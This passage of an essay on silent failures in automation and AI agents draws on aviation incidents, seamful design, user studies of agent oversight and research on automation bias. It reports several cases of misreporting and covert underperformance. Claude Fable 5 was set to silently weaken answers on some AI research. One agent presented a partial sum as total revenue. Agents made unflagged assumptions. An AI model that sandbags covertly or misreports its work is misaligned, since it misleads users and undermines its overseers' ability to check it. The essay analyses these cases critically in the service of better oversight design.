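Designers need a reason to override such preferences, and Google had a good one. People who ignore a real attack can lose their passwords or money, and the new warning still let them continue. But many SSL warnings are false alarms, so the redesign must also have turned people away from harmless sites. Felt and colleagues wanted to convince users without confusing or tricking them, and they considered users' poor understanding a failure.

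The model of inconsistent preferences does not supply a reason by itself. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the reflective side's wishes are the person's actual preferences. That's plausible for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling. With agents, a person may choose the quiet option on reflection, as the retail manager would if the notes were nearly always trivial.

### A test with random defaults

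The two views predict different choices after people have used different defaults and learned the results. An experiment could first ask users of an agent whether they prefer a version that hides its failures or one that adds a short note to each, then randomly assign them to one of the two. Neither version would interrupt them, so researchers would not mistake a dislike of interruptions for a dislike of seeing failures.

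After three months, the company would tell each user how many errors had reached her, how many notes she would have received and how long they would have taken to read. She would then choose a version for the next three months, with neither option preselected and both equally easy to pick.

If people have firm preferences, the two groups should make similar choices, but if design creates the preference, each group should tend to keep the version it started with. Suppose 80% of those who started with the quiet version choose it, compared with 50% of those who started with notes. Both views would then be partly right, because the starting default would account for a difference of 30 percentage points, but half of the people who were used to seeing failures would still have switched to the quiet version.

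A few precautions would make the result more convincing:

- The analysis should include people who quit, since they may be the ones who disliked their version most.
- Some users should try both versions before choosing, because people may stay with what they know simply to avoid learning something new.
- Users should also say how much money or time they would give up to get their choice, since Slovic's gamblers answered differently when they had to name a price.

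Large companies could easily run such a test. Hwang and colleagues, for example, drew on about 4,000 experiments in Microsoft's live products. Telling users honestly how many errors had reached them would be hard, because the company would first have to find the failures its product had missed.

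## The view that automation should show its failures

Supporters of the third view care less about which product people would choose than about what people can do when it goes wrong. The psychologist Donald Norman made this case at a meeting of the Royal Society in London in 1989. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blamed industrial accidents on poor feedback, while many critics at the time blamed too much automation. He argued that automatic equipment worked well under normal conditions but gave its operators too little information to take over when conditions changed.

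Norman imagines one captain who hands control to the autopilot and another who hands it to the first officer. If the plane starts pulling to one side, the autopilot corrects it and the crew may never notice. The first officer corrects it too, but he would probably also mention that he keeps having to correct more and wonder aloud why. The captain can then investigate, even if the first officer doesn't know what is wrong.

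A captain reported a similar incident to NASA in 1987. The second officer mentioned that one fuel tank was losing fuel although all three engines were drawing from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing and then noticed that the control wheel had turned to the right. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, and the autopilot had been compensating for the imbalance.

Any of the three crew members could have seen the wheel turning, but none of them noticed it. When Norman took part in an informal replay of the incident in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed it again, although he had read the report beforehand.

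Norman also gives an example without automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, and perhaps died, during the approach. The first officer said that they were too low and got no answer. But this captain hardly ever answered, so the first officer couldn't tell from his silence that anything was wrong. Similarly, if the retail manager's agent never notes problems, she can't tell from a report without notes whether there were any.

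Norman thought designers left out feedback mainly because the automation could work without it. For example, a designer asked to build a device that keeps a plane level has finished once the plane stays level.

### China Airlines Flight 006

Norman also discussed a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific on February 19, 1985, with 274 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), which reconstructs the flight almost second by second, differs from his short account in an important way.

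The plane was cruising at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The other engines pushed harder on the left, which made the plane turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder. The autopilot couldn't use the rudder, so it used control surfaces on the wings, turning the captain's control wheel to the left. It could turn the wheel no further than 22.9 degrees.

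| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the plane |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, as the captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

The plane then rolled completely over and dived. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet and landed in San Francisco with parts of the tail missing. Two people were seriously injured.

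The crew knew that the engine had failed, because the flight engineer had told the captain and tried to restart it, although Norman wrote that they were unaware of the developing problem. They did not know how much the autopilot was doing to keep the plane level, or that it could do no more. Its shrinking margin of control was not visible. For over a minute after the engine flamed out, the plane stayed within a few degrees of level while the control wheel moved from 7 degrees to its limit.

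The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. But it mainly blamed the captain, who was preoccupied with the engine and the falling airspeed and did not monitor his instruments properly. It named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. His training manual said to trim the rudder and disconnect the autopilot after an engine failure. He did not use the rudder before losing control and left the autopilot on for three minutes and 40 seconds after the trouble began.

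More feedback might not have helped the captain if it had come from another dial. He overlooked the instrument showing the plane's bank, even though it was right beside the airspeed indicator he was watching and showed the plane tipping to the right for about 50 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot. A spoken message that the autopilot had reached its limit would have been harder to miss, and it would have come 67 seconds before he disconnected it. Hidden compensation also doesn't always lead to disaster. The same engine had lost power on two flights earlier that week, and both crews restarted it and flew on.

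The 747's autopilot was doing what the captain had asked. In the 1990s, the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied newer cockpits in which the automation could also change flight modes without a direct command. This surprised pilots who had not noticed the change.

Norman wanted automation to give a continual, unobtrusive commentary, like the talk of a good crew, but he admitted that nobody knew how to build it. Existing attempts either gave too little information or became a nagging "back-seat driver". He did not want more alarms, because he thought cockpits already had too many unreliable ones, each set off when a single reading crossed a threshold. Any competent programmer could add a warning about a turning wheel, he wrote, but the next problem would involve some other part of the plane.

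AI agents have removed part of this obstacle because they can describe in plain words a problem that no programmer foresaw, but they don't do so reliably. The agent that Kaynar and colleagues describe, for example, added up half a table and presented the sum as total revenue, when it could easily have mentioned the missing rows.

In a later essay on automated cars, Norman argued that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people supervising it learn to expect it to work. If he is right, people will need clear signals of failure more as failures become rarer, because they will be watching less closely.

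### Seamful design

Computer scientists reached a similar position while thinking about phones and wireless networks. Mark Weiser, who helped develop the idea of calm technology, also spoke in the 1990s of systems with "beautiful seams". Matthew Chalmers and Ian MacColl later developed his remarks into seamful design. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a map of Wi-Fi strength in each part of a building. Someone with a weak connection can use the map to see where to move, even though it doesn't improve the network.

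Weiser evidently saw no contradiction between calm technology and visible seams. In *Beautiful Seams* (2019), Sarah Inman and David Ribes similarly questioned the habit of treating seamless and seamful design as opposites. Both kinds of design reveal some things and conceal others. The Wi-Fi map is useful partly because it leaves out radio channels, cables and almost everything else about the network.

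Ehsan and colleagues applied seamful design to explainable AI (XAI), which tries to help people understand an AI system's decisions. They use "seam" for a mismatch between what developers assumed and what happens in use. In their example, a bank's AI rejects a loan application from Ahmed, a very good customer. Nadia, the loan officer, looks at the factors behind the decision and finds nothing wrong. But the developers last updated the system in 2020, when applicants could have at most three active loans. New rules in 2021 raised the limit to five, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia knew about the mismatch, she could order a manual review.

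They devised a process for finding such seams and deciding which ones to show:

1. The team imagines what could go wrong for different users, such as an inexperienced loan officer who trusts the AI too much.
2. The team asks what it would do if it wanted to cause that breakdown. It looks for answers at six stages, from collecting the data to maintaining the finished system, and writes down each seam as a gap between expectation and reality.
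3. The team picks the seams to put on a card for the user. A seam qualifies if it helps her act on the AI's recommendation, justify rejecting it, or adapt it to her own purposes. The team can hide the others.

The researchers guided 43 people through this process using the loan example, in sessions averaging 65 minutes. Five were loan officers, and the rest included data scientists, designers, product managers and AI researchers. The participants wrote down 85 seams and chose to show 47. Of those 47, 35 arose after the system was in use, such as conflicting reports from different credit bureaus. The most popular breakdown, which 17 participants worked on, was the danger that officers would rely too much on the AI or lose their skills.

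Participants said they liked the process, but they were talking to the researchers who had just led them through it. Nobody used the cards to decide on real loans, so the study doesn't show whether the cards would help officers catch wrong rejections, or whether they would also make officers doubt correct ones. Ehsan and colleagues describe their findings as formative rather than evaluative.

Another limitation of the cards is that they describe general weaknesses, while a note about a missing shop points to an error in one particular report. Nadia would still have to connect the outdated rule with Ahmed's four loans. The cards also can't include seams the team didn't foresee. They are probably most useful for known problems that developers can't fix immediately, such as a change in the law before the next update.

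### Showing every failure or only the useful ones

The stronger version of the third view is that a system should show every failure, because designers can't know in advance which will matter. The weaker version is that it should show only failures that users can act on. The participants in the Seamful XAI study followed the weaker version when they left out 38 of their 85 seams. Some worried about "seam bloat", in which a team overwhelms users with warnings.

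The weaker version makes better use of people's attention. If the sales agent loses its connection for a second and then retries successfully, the manager has nothing to do. Notes about such events would make the one about the twelfth shop easy to miss. A later section covers evidence that people stop responding to alarms that are usually false.

But several events can call for action together even if none does individually. Every correction by the 747's autopilot was routine, so a filter that judged each one separately would have hidden them all. The crew needed to know that the corrections were growing. The manager could likewise ignore one damaged file that her agent had replaced from a backup, but 20 in a month would suggest that her storage was failing.

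The weaker version also gives a lot of power to whoever decides what is useful. One participant in the Seamful XAI study expected a company's product team and its AI ethics team to disagree about which seams to show, because the product team would be concerned about the launch. Usefulness also varies between users, since a new loan officer may not know what to do with a fact that an experienced one would act on immediately.

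A reasonable compromise is to record every failure, show the ones that probably call for action, and let users look up the rest. This works only if users can look up the other failures easily and the summary gives them a reason to do so. Anthropic tried this kind of design for Claude Code in 2026, and many developers disliked it.

### The dispute over file names in Claude Code

Until February 2026, Claude Code listed the name of each file it read. An update replaced the names with a summary such as "Read 3 files". Users could still see the details by pressing a keyboard shortcut, according to the software company Tessl.

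File names can reveal a mistake, even though reading a file doesn't itself signal a failure. Suppose a programmer asks Claude to fix the login page, and it opens three files from an old version that the company abandoned a year ago. Claude has no error to report because the files opened normally. The programmer would recognise the names at once and stop it, but "Read 3 files" would look the same whichever files it had opened. Tessl similarly said that the names help developers steer the agent and catch mistakes before they spread.

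Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, defended the change on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He said it was meant to reduce cognitive overload and make the display easier to follow. The argument is serious because an agent may read dozens of files, and a long list can push more important messages off the screen.

Anthropic also revised verbose mode, a more detailed display, for people who wanted the names, but some users still objected. One told Cherny that the new mode was no substitute for the old list and that the change had also ruined verbose mode for people who wanted full detail. Others found it still far too wordy and lost their place when they switched to it to check one result. Another said that users shouldn't have to learn so many settings, and asked for at least a few days of messages explaining how to get the names back.

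The complaints support the distinction between showing information and interrupting the user. The old list did not stop Claude or require an answer, so a programmer could turn off every permission prompt and still want the list. Some people who want fewer interruptions may want more information because they have given up the chance to check each action beforehand.

It is much harder to say how many users felt this way. Programmers who missed the file names had more reason to post than those who liked the shorter display or never noticed the change. Some of the anger may also have come from the change itself. One critic argued that the old display had been working well and Anthropic should leave it alone, which people often say about products they are used to. If Claude Code had always shown "Read 3 files", fewer people might have asked for file names.

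We also can't tell from the dispute whether the names helped people catch errors. Developers said the names helped, but they could have been mistaken. Later sections describe experiments in which people reviewed records of an agent's work. Anthropic could learn more about demand by randomly assigning new users a default display, since they wouldn't be used to the old one.

Similar complaints returned in May. Tangermann's *Anthropic Customers Creeped Out by Its Newest Models* relays a Bloomberg report that developers at Claude Code workshops in London worried about how much autonomy agents were getting. Some pointed out that recent versions no longer displayed text describing Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning it works through to reach an answer. Cat Wu, the head of product, replied that the system was "incredibly secure" and that the problem was poor communication rather than a lack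 of controls. Her answer addressed whether Claude was safe to use, but not some developers' wish to follow its reasoning.

### Covert limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5, would silently limit its help with some AI research. To justify this, the company referred to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to questions about designing chips for machine learning.

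For the user, a deliberately weakened answer is a silent failure. An engineer who gets a refusal can ask a colleague or try another model. If she gets a bad design that looks like Claude's best effort, she may spend weeks on it or conclude that her idea doesn't work.

Anthropic disclosed the policy and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The risk was negligible for most customers but could have been large for the affected organisations. If they used Claude about as much as the average customer, around 30% of their requests would have fallen under the policy, with a smaller share for heavier users. None of them could tell which answers to distrust, so the announcement gave them reason to doubt every answer in the field.

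Anthropic presumably kept the limits covert because researchers would have known from a visible refusal exactly when to switch to another company's model. Both versions of the third view would require a signal here for the same reason, since users could have acted on it and the company stood to gain if they didn't.

Anthropic withdrew the policy after what Willison called "widespread outrage from the research community". Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". These critics were also self-selected, and many worked in the field that the limits targeted. They may have objected to losing the help as much as to the secrecy. Their reaction would be better evidence about silent failures if Anthropic had also tried refusing openly and received fewer complaints.

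## Whether what people choose, say and benefit from agree

The three views rest on different kinds of evidence. The first relies on what people choose, but supporters of the second attribute those choices largely to design. Supporters of the third rely on how well people cope when something goes wrong, and they can also cite people who say they want to be told when it does.

The dispute would matter little if these measures agreed, because a researcher could then use whichever was cheapest.

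### Preference and performance in usability research

*Measuring usability* (Nielsen and Levy, 1994) divides usability measures into preference, or how much users like a system, and performance, or how capably they use it. Performance predicted preference in about three-quarters of the cases reviewed. A company that builds what people like will therefore usually build something they can use well, but a quarter of cases is still a lot of exceptions when errors have serious consequences.

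Bailey (1993) argued for separating users' preferences from their performance. He wrote that designers seldom have time to optimise both, and that only performance tests can ensure that people will perform acceptably. Andre and Wickens (1995) discussed why people sometimes want what isn't best for them. One reason is that people misjudge how much help they need. For example, a driver who overrates her reactions may switch off an automatic braking system that would have protected her.

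Later work found that users' satisfaction was only weakly related to their performance overall. Hornbæk and Law's *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* used the raw data from 73 studies. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.196 with efficiency, such as the time a task took, and 0.164 with effectiveness, such as the number of errors. Differences in effectiveness therefore account for less than 3% of the variation in satisfaction.

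This doesn't necessarily contradict the three-quarters figure. If one design is clearly better, most people may do better with it and like it more on average. But tastes and skills vary so much that one person's rating is still a poor guide to how well that person did.

The timing of the question matters too. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) found weaker correlations when people rated a whole test than when they rated each task. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ* describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their accuracy while they worked predicted their performance better than ratings they gave afterwards. So a rating beside each sales report would probably be a better guide to quality than a yearly satisfaction survey.

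### Designs that make people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that pushes people to think about a decision before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

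Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. Others had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
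| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. This is an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, between what researchers usually call small (0.2) and medium (0.5). But people without AI still did far better on the questions that the AI got wrong, so these designs undid only part of the harm.

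The forcing designs also made no difference to overall accuracy. Judging by the averages, people using them lost about as many right answers when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. Someone who preferred the quicker version therefore gave up no accuracy on average. The forcing designs would be better only where following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a prescription.

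Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings support this only weakly, because the gap between 3.78 and 3.62 could easily be due to chance. The conclusion is based mainly on correlations, in which people who liked and trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. The easier designs may have both pleased and misled people, or some people may be more trusting, and so more likely to give high ratings and to follow bad advice.

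People liked working without an AI least, and this was the clearest difference in their preferences. They also did worst without it overall, so their preference matched what helped them, except on the questions the AI got wrong.

None of the forcing designs showed people when the AI was wrong, so the experiment is better evidence about friction than about visible failures. One version without forcing came closer to signaling failure by displaying the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, but people did no better with it than with the explanation alone.

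### Checking a web agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people can inspect an agent's steps. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and records its actions in text and screenshots. Each of their three studies had only 12 participants, so one or two unusual people can change a result. All the participants worked at a large technology company, and eight of those in the second study had also been in the first.

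In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save at an aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth pass and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Many found the record too long and repetitive to check easily. One participant saw that the agent hadn't used the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

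The second study compared three shorter displays:

- a flowchart of the agent's main steps;
- a written answer with links to the evidence, called the citation display;
- a specification, which listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed.

Participants also ranked these against the full record, which stayed available throughout. A rank of 1 is the best.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Average time per task | Average rank for preference | Average rank for help with checking |
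|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 390 seconds | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Citation | 52% | 390 seconds | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Specification | 65% | 525 seconds | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Full record | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | 3.00 | 2.00 |

People liked the specification most and caught the most errors with it, although it took them the longest to use. This suggests that people don't always prefer the display that takes the least effort. Some who praised the specification liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and one liked seeing what the agent had failed to find.

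The percentages are based on small numbers, 15 of 23 wrong answers with the specification and nine of 23 with the flowchart. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have had easier errors. The citation display would have ranked first if one participant had swapped it with the specification. Every display, including the full record, was the favourite of at least one participant and the least favourite of another.

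The rankings also changed with the question, much as the preferences of Slovic's gamblers did. People liked the full record least, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they would help with checking put it first. A company that asked only which display people preferred would have dropped the full record, which it might have kept if it had asked which display they would want when checking an answer.

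Showing the agent's steps sometimes reassured people when it should have worried them. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach looked reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly. The retail manager could read that her agent had opened the sales files, added the totals and checked the sum without learning that one file was missing.

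For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the full record with the requirements and assumptions from the specification. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark meant the answer was unknown, and a red cross marked a contradiction. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

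| | Old interface | New interface | Effect size (Hedges' *g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7), when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

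People seemed to find errors faster with the new interface, but the confidence interval includes no difference. Accuracy barely improved. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small improvement came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old one.

The more worrying result is that people who missed an error were more confident with the new interface, though the interval for this increase only just excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed, because the ticks were based on the agent's own account of its work. The interface made assumptions and gaps visible, but it also showed a tick when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement.

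Participants could use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life. The study therefore doesn't show how well people would do with either interface at work under time pressure.

### What people ask for

Interviews and trial sessions reveal wishes that choices can't, because people can describe a product that nobody sells. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study led by researchers at Apple, Cheng, Liang and colleagues watched people use an agent that operates websites. Twenty people tried to book a holiday rental or shop online while a researcher secretly played the agent, according to *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025). The tasks included ambiguous requests,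 errors and high-risk actions.

According to MacDailyNews' *Apple studies what real users expect from AI agents* (2026), people who were unfamiliar with a website wanted to see more of the agent's steps and to have it pause for confirmation, even when little was at stake. People also wanted more control over actions with real consequences, such as buying something or contacting someone on their behalf. They quickly lost trust in an agent that made silent assumptions or errors.

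The last finding fits the third view, but it can cover only the silent errors people discovered. The study also didn't test whether the steps and pauses people asked for would have helped them find more silent errors.

People can want both more information and less of it. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed how companies marketed 102 agents, then watched 31 people use two of them, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The tasks were simple and the agents generally impressed participants, but participants struggled because they were expected to trust the agents before the agents had proved reliable, and because the agents overwhelmed them with communication.

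Those complaints are compatible, since an agent can send many messages without giving users a reason to trust the result. The retail manager might receive 40 updates about the files her agent was opening and still not know whether the total was complete. She could reasonably ask for fewer updates and a better account of what was missing.

In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) had 45 people from a car company try two versions of a voice assistant in a mock-up of a car before asking for their views. For a typical task, the assistant had to find a contact's address in an email, plan the route and add a charging stop if the battery would run low. One version acknowledged the request and then said nothing until it had the result, while the other gave an update every five seconds. Both took the same time, either 26 or 45 seconds depending on the task.

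Updates made the assistant feel much faster, with an effect size of 1.01. On the longer task, average ratings of its speed rose from 3.6 to 5.0 out of 7. Ratings of the overall experience and trust also improved, with effect sizes of 0.54 and 0.38. People reported slightly less mental load with the updates (−0.26), mainly because they were less frustrated, although Kirmayr and colleagues had expected the updates to increase it. The benefits appeared both when people were only sitting in the car and when they also had to keep a simulated car in its lane.

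These results count against the view that people always want automation to be quiet. They are weaker evidence for visible failures, because the scripted assistant completed every task, so the news people welcomed was that the work was going well. The silent version was also unusually quiet, and on the longer task people heard nothing about the result for 33 seconds. Kirmayr and colleagues argue from earlier research that a bare "working on it" would help less than real information, but they didn't test such a message.

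In interviews afterwards, participants said they would want fewer updates once the assistant had proved reliable. "With more trust, it can say less," one said. They still wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous or when a mistake could be serious, such as contacting the wrong person, but one was happy to let it choose the faster option for a stop at McDonald's. Many also wanted a way to mute it. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand, which is roughly what these participants predicted of themselves, but nobody in the car study used the assistant long enough to test that prediction.

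Ryan Buell and Michael Norton studied a similar effect in *The Labor Illusion* (2011). They used the term "operational transparency" for a company showing customers the work it is doing for them. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise the experiments. On self-service websites, showing the work raised satisfaction and the value people saw in the service, compared with a progress bar. When the outcome was poor, showing the work made people value the service less.

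A company that followed such ratings would learn to show its work when the results were good and hide it when they weren't. The third view recommends nearly the opposite. A traveller who watches a website search 30 airlines may value the service more, but she also needs to know which airline's prices it failed to load.

### Differences between people and situations

Averages can hide differences between users. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. In the higher-scoring half, forcing designs cut overreliance from 77% to 57%, but participants preferred the simpler designs, rating them 3.75 out of 5 and the forcing designs 3.44. In the other half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, which could have been due to chance, and ratings hardly differed.

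The two falls, of 20 and 13 points, don't establish that the groups differ, even though only one is statistically significant. But the ratings do count against the simple explanation that lazy users resist thinking and thoughtful ones welcome it. People who enjoy mental effort may still resent a computer that makes them wait 30 seconds.

People also react differently to information about how things are going. In an experiment by Miller (1987), which Li and colleagues describe, students taking a test could check a light that showed how well they were doing. Most of those who tend to seek information when they feel threatened found the light comforting. About half of those who tend to avoid such information said the light made them tense or broke their concentration. A running list of an agent's problems might likewise help some managers and distract others.

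Li and colleagues collected such research to build MemPABench, which tests whether AI agents can learn how a person wants them to behave. It covers 14 choices an agent has to make, four of which bear directly on whether automation should be seamless.

| What the agent must decide | Possible settings | Related traits |
|---|---|---|
| How much progress to report | Only the result; a sentence before and after; a sentence for every step | Seeking or avoiding information under threat |
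| When to ask for approval | Before every draft or change; before important changes and anything it sends; never, with a report afterwards | Desire for control |
| Whether to express uncertainty | Show it or hide it | Wish to hear about uncertainty; need for a firm answer |
| How to fill gaps in a request | Guess; ask everything at once; ask one question at a time | Tolerance of ambiguity; need for a firm answer |

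Li and colleagues present most of the links between traits and settings as expectations. The settings can also vary independently. Someone could want no progress reports, but want to approve anything that leaves the company and be told clearly about every doubt. A designer would learn little from asking that person whether they prefer seamless automation.

The situation can matter as much as the person. Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Li and colleagues also summarise, tested an agent that posted messages in a group chat for its user. People trusted it more when it asked for approval only of messages it had flagged as sensitive than when it asked about every message. They trusted it no more when it asked about every message than when it never asked. If the researchers had compared only those two, they might have concluded that asking for approval made no difference to trust.

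MemPABench doesn't show what real people prefer, because its four users are simulations based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the US version of *The Office*. The simulated users want different settings at work and in their personal lives in 18 of 56 cases, but that figure reflects how Li and colleagues built the test and isn't an estimate for the population.

The agents in the test were poor at learning their users' preferences, which is an obvious solution if people and situations differ this much. After 99 sessions with a user, agents with the best of four memory systems picked the right setting 59.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% for agents with no memory and an expected 45.2% for random guessing. When Li and colleagues told the agents the right setting, they nearly always selected it, but some then didn't act in line with it, for example by giving reasons to a user who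 wanted none.

With the best memory system, the agent also carried settings over between work and personal life in about a quarter of the cases where a user wanted them to differ. The retail manager might tell her agent to stop reporting every substitution in her weekly groceries, and then find that it had also stopped mentioning missing shops at work.

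## What silent failures do to trust and error detection

People learn how reliable a system is mainly from the mistakes they notice. If most of its mistakes are silent, the system will seem more reliable than it is, and people will see less reason to check for mistakes.

Suppose the retail manager's agent gets 10 reports in every 100 wrong, and she notices 12% of the wrong ones. On average she notices 1.2 errors in 100 reports, so the agent appears to be 98.8% reliable when it is really 90% reliable. In general:

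Apparent reliability = 1 − (error rate × share of errors noticed)

She plans to start checking the reports if reliability seems to fall below 95%, but it seems to be 98.8%, so she never starts. As long as she notices only 12% of errors, the agent would have to get about 42 reports in 100 wrong before she started checking.

But the share of errors she notices depends on whether she checks. Suppose careful checking would catch 80% of them:

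| Her habit | Share of errors noticed | Apparent reliability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't check | 12% | 98.8% | She carries on without checking |
| Checks every report | 80% | 92% | She keeps checking |

Either habit sustains itself, even though the agent is equally unreliable in both cases, and luck can decide which one she falls into. If she keeps a running score from the first report, noticing a single error in the first 19 reports takes the score below 95%. The chance of that is about one in five.

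She can get out of the trap by checking some reports whether or not she suspects anything. If she carefully checked 30 reports picked at random, she would find 2.4 errors on average. The agent would then appear 92% reliable, which is low enough for her to start checking the rest.

Few people keep such a score. People also hear about errors from colleagues, and they remember costly mistakes longer than trivial ones. The calculation shows how silent failures could stop people from checking, but it takes experiments to find out whether this happens.

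### Attention in cockpits and cars

Psychologists call the tendency to monitor automation too little "complacency". In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first empirical evidence of how it affects performance. They had 40 people use a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the plane's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves.

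For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one.

The manager's rule does not fully explain this result. She responds only to how reliable the agent seems, but some participants in the constant condition had a routine that was consistently poor. Changes in reliability seem to keep people more alert than a steady level does. An agent that makes errors at a steady rate may therefore get less scrutiny than one whose error rate varies from week to week.

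When participants had nothing to do except monitor the systems, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. The captain of China Airlines Flight 006, by contrast, was also dealing with a failed engine. People usually automate a task so that they can do something else, which makes it hard to expect them to supervise the automation closely.

Drivers face the same problem at 70 miles per hour. *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) studied what happens when automated driving fails without warning while the driver is busy with a non-driving-related task (NDRT). Thirty people each took two 12-minute motorway drives in a simulator with their hands off the wheel. Six times in each drive, the automation switched off and the steering shifted by 0.2 degrees, so the car began to move very slightly sideways.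 The dashboard display also changed, but no alert drew attention to it.

On one drive, participants only had to watch the road and read out words from roadside signs. On the other, they also searched for upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen. They all eventually noticed and responded to every failure on both drives, but they took longer to take over and strayed out of their lane more often when they also had to find the arrows.

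The detection rate was 100%, but participants knew from their instructions that the automation would fail without warning, and it did so every few minutes. A driver whose car has worked perfectly for a year would be much less prepared. A car's drift also becomes noticeable sooner or later, while a wrong sales total can go unnoticed in a spreadsheet for months.

How obvious a failure is also matters in driving. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) found in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* that how quickly drivers responded to a steering failure, and how they corrected it, depended on its severity and the drivers' mental load.

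Louw and colleagues did not include a request to take over in any of their drives, so their study doesn't show how much a warning would have helped. Earlier research had found that drivers struggle to resume control safely even when warned. And a system can only warn people about problems it detects. Louw and colleagues describe how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Its software had classified the pedestrian as a false positive and did not identify a need for evasive action until the second before impact. The safety driver, who could have braked, was watching a show on a phone.

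### Accepting wrong advice

Complacent people fail to look, but people can also look at a wrong answer and accept it. Psychologists usually call this second error automation bias, although they disagree about whether it is separate from complacency. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants, published between 2015 and April 2025. The most common measure of the bias was how often people agreed with an AI when it was wrong.

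Some of the clearest results come from medicine. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with the help of suggestions that they took to be an AI's:

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with incorrect suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, experience made little difference, so a hospital that reviewed only those cases could hardly tell its best radiologists from its newest. Experience mattered much more when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those cases right.

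Several other studies in the review bear on silent failures:

- Nourani and colleagues (2022) found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. People who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated the system. Early luck could have a similar effect on the retail manager.
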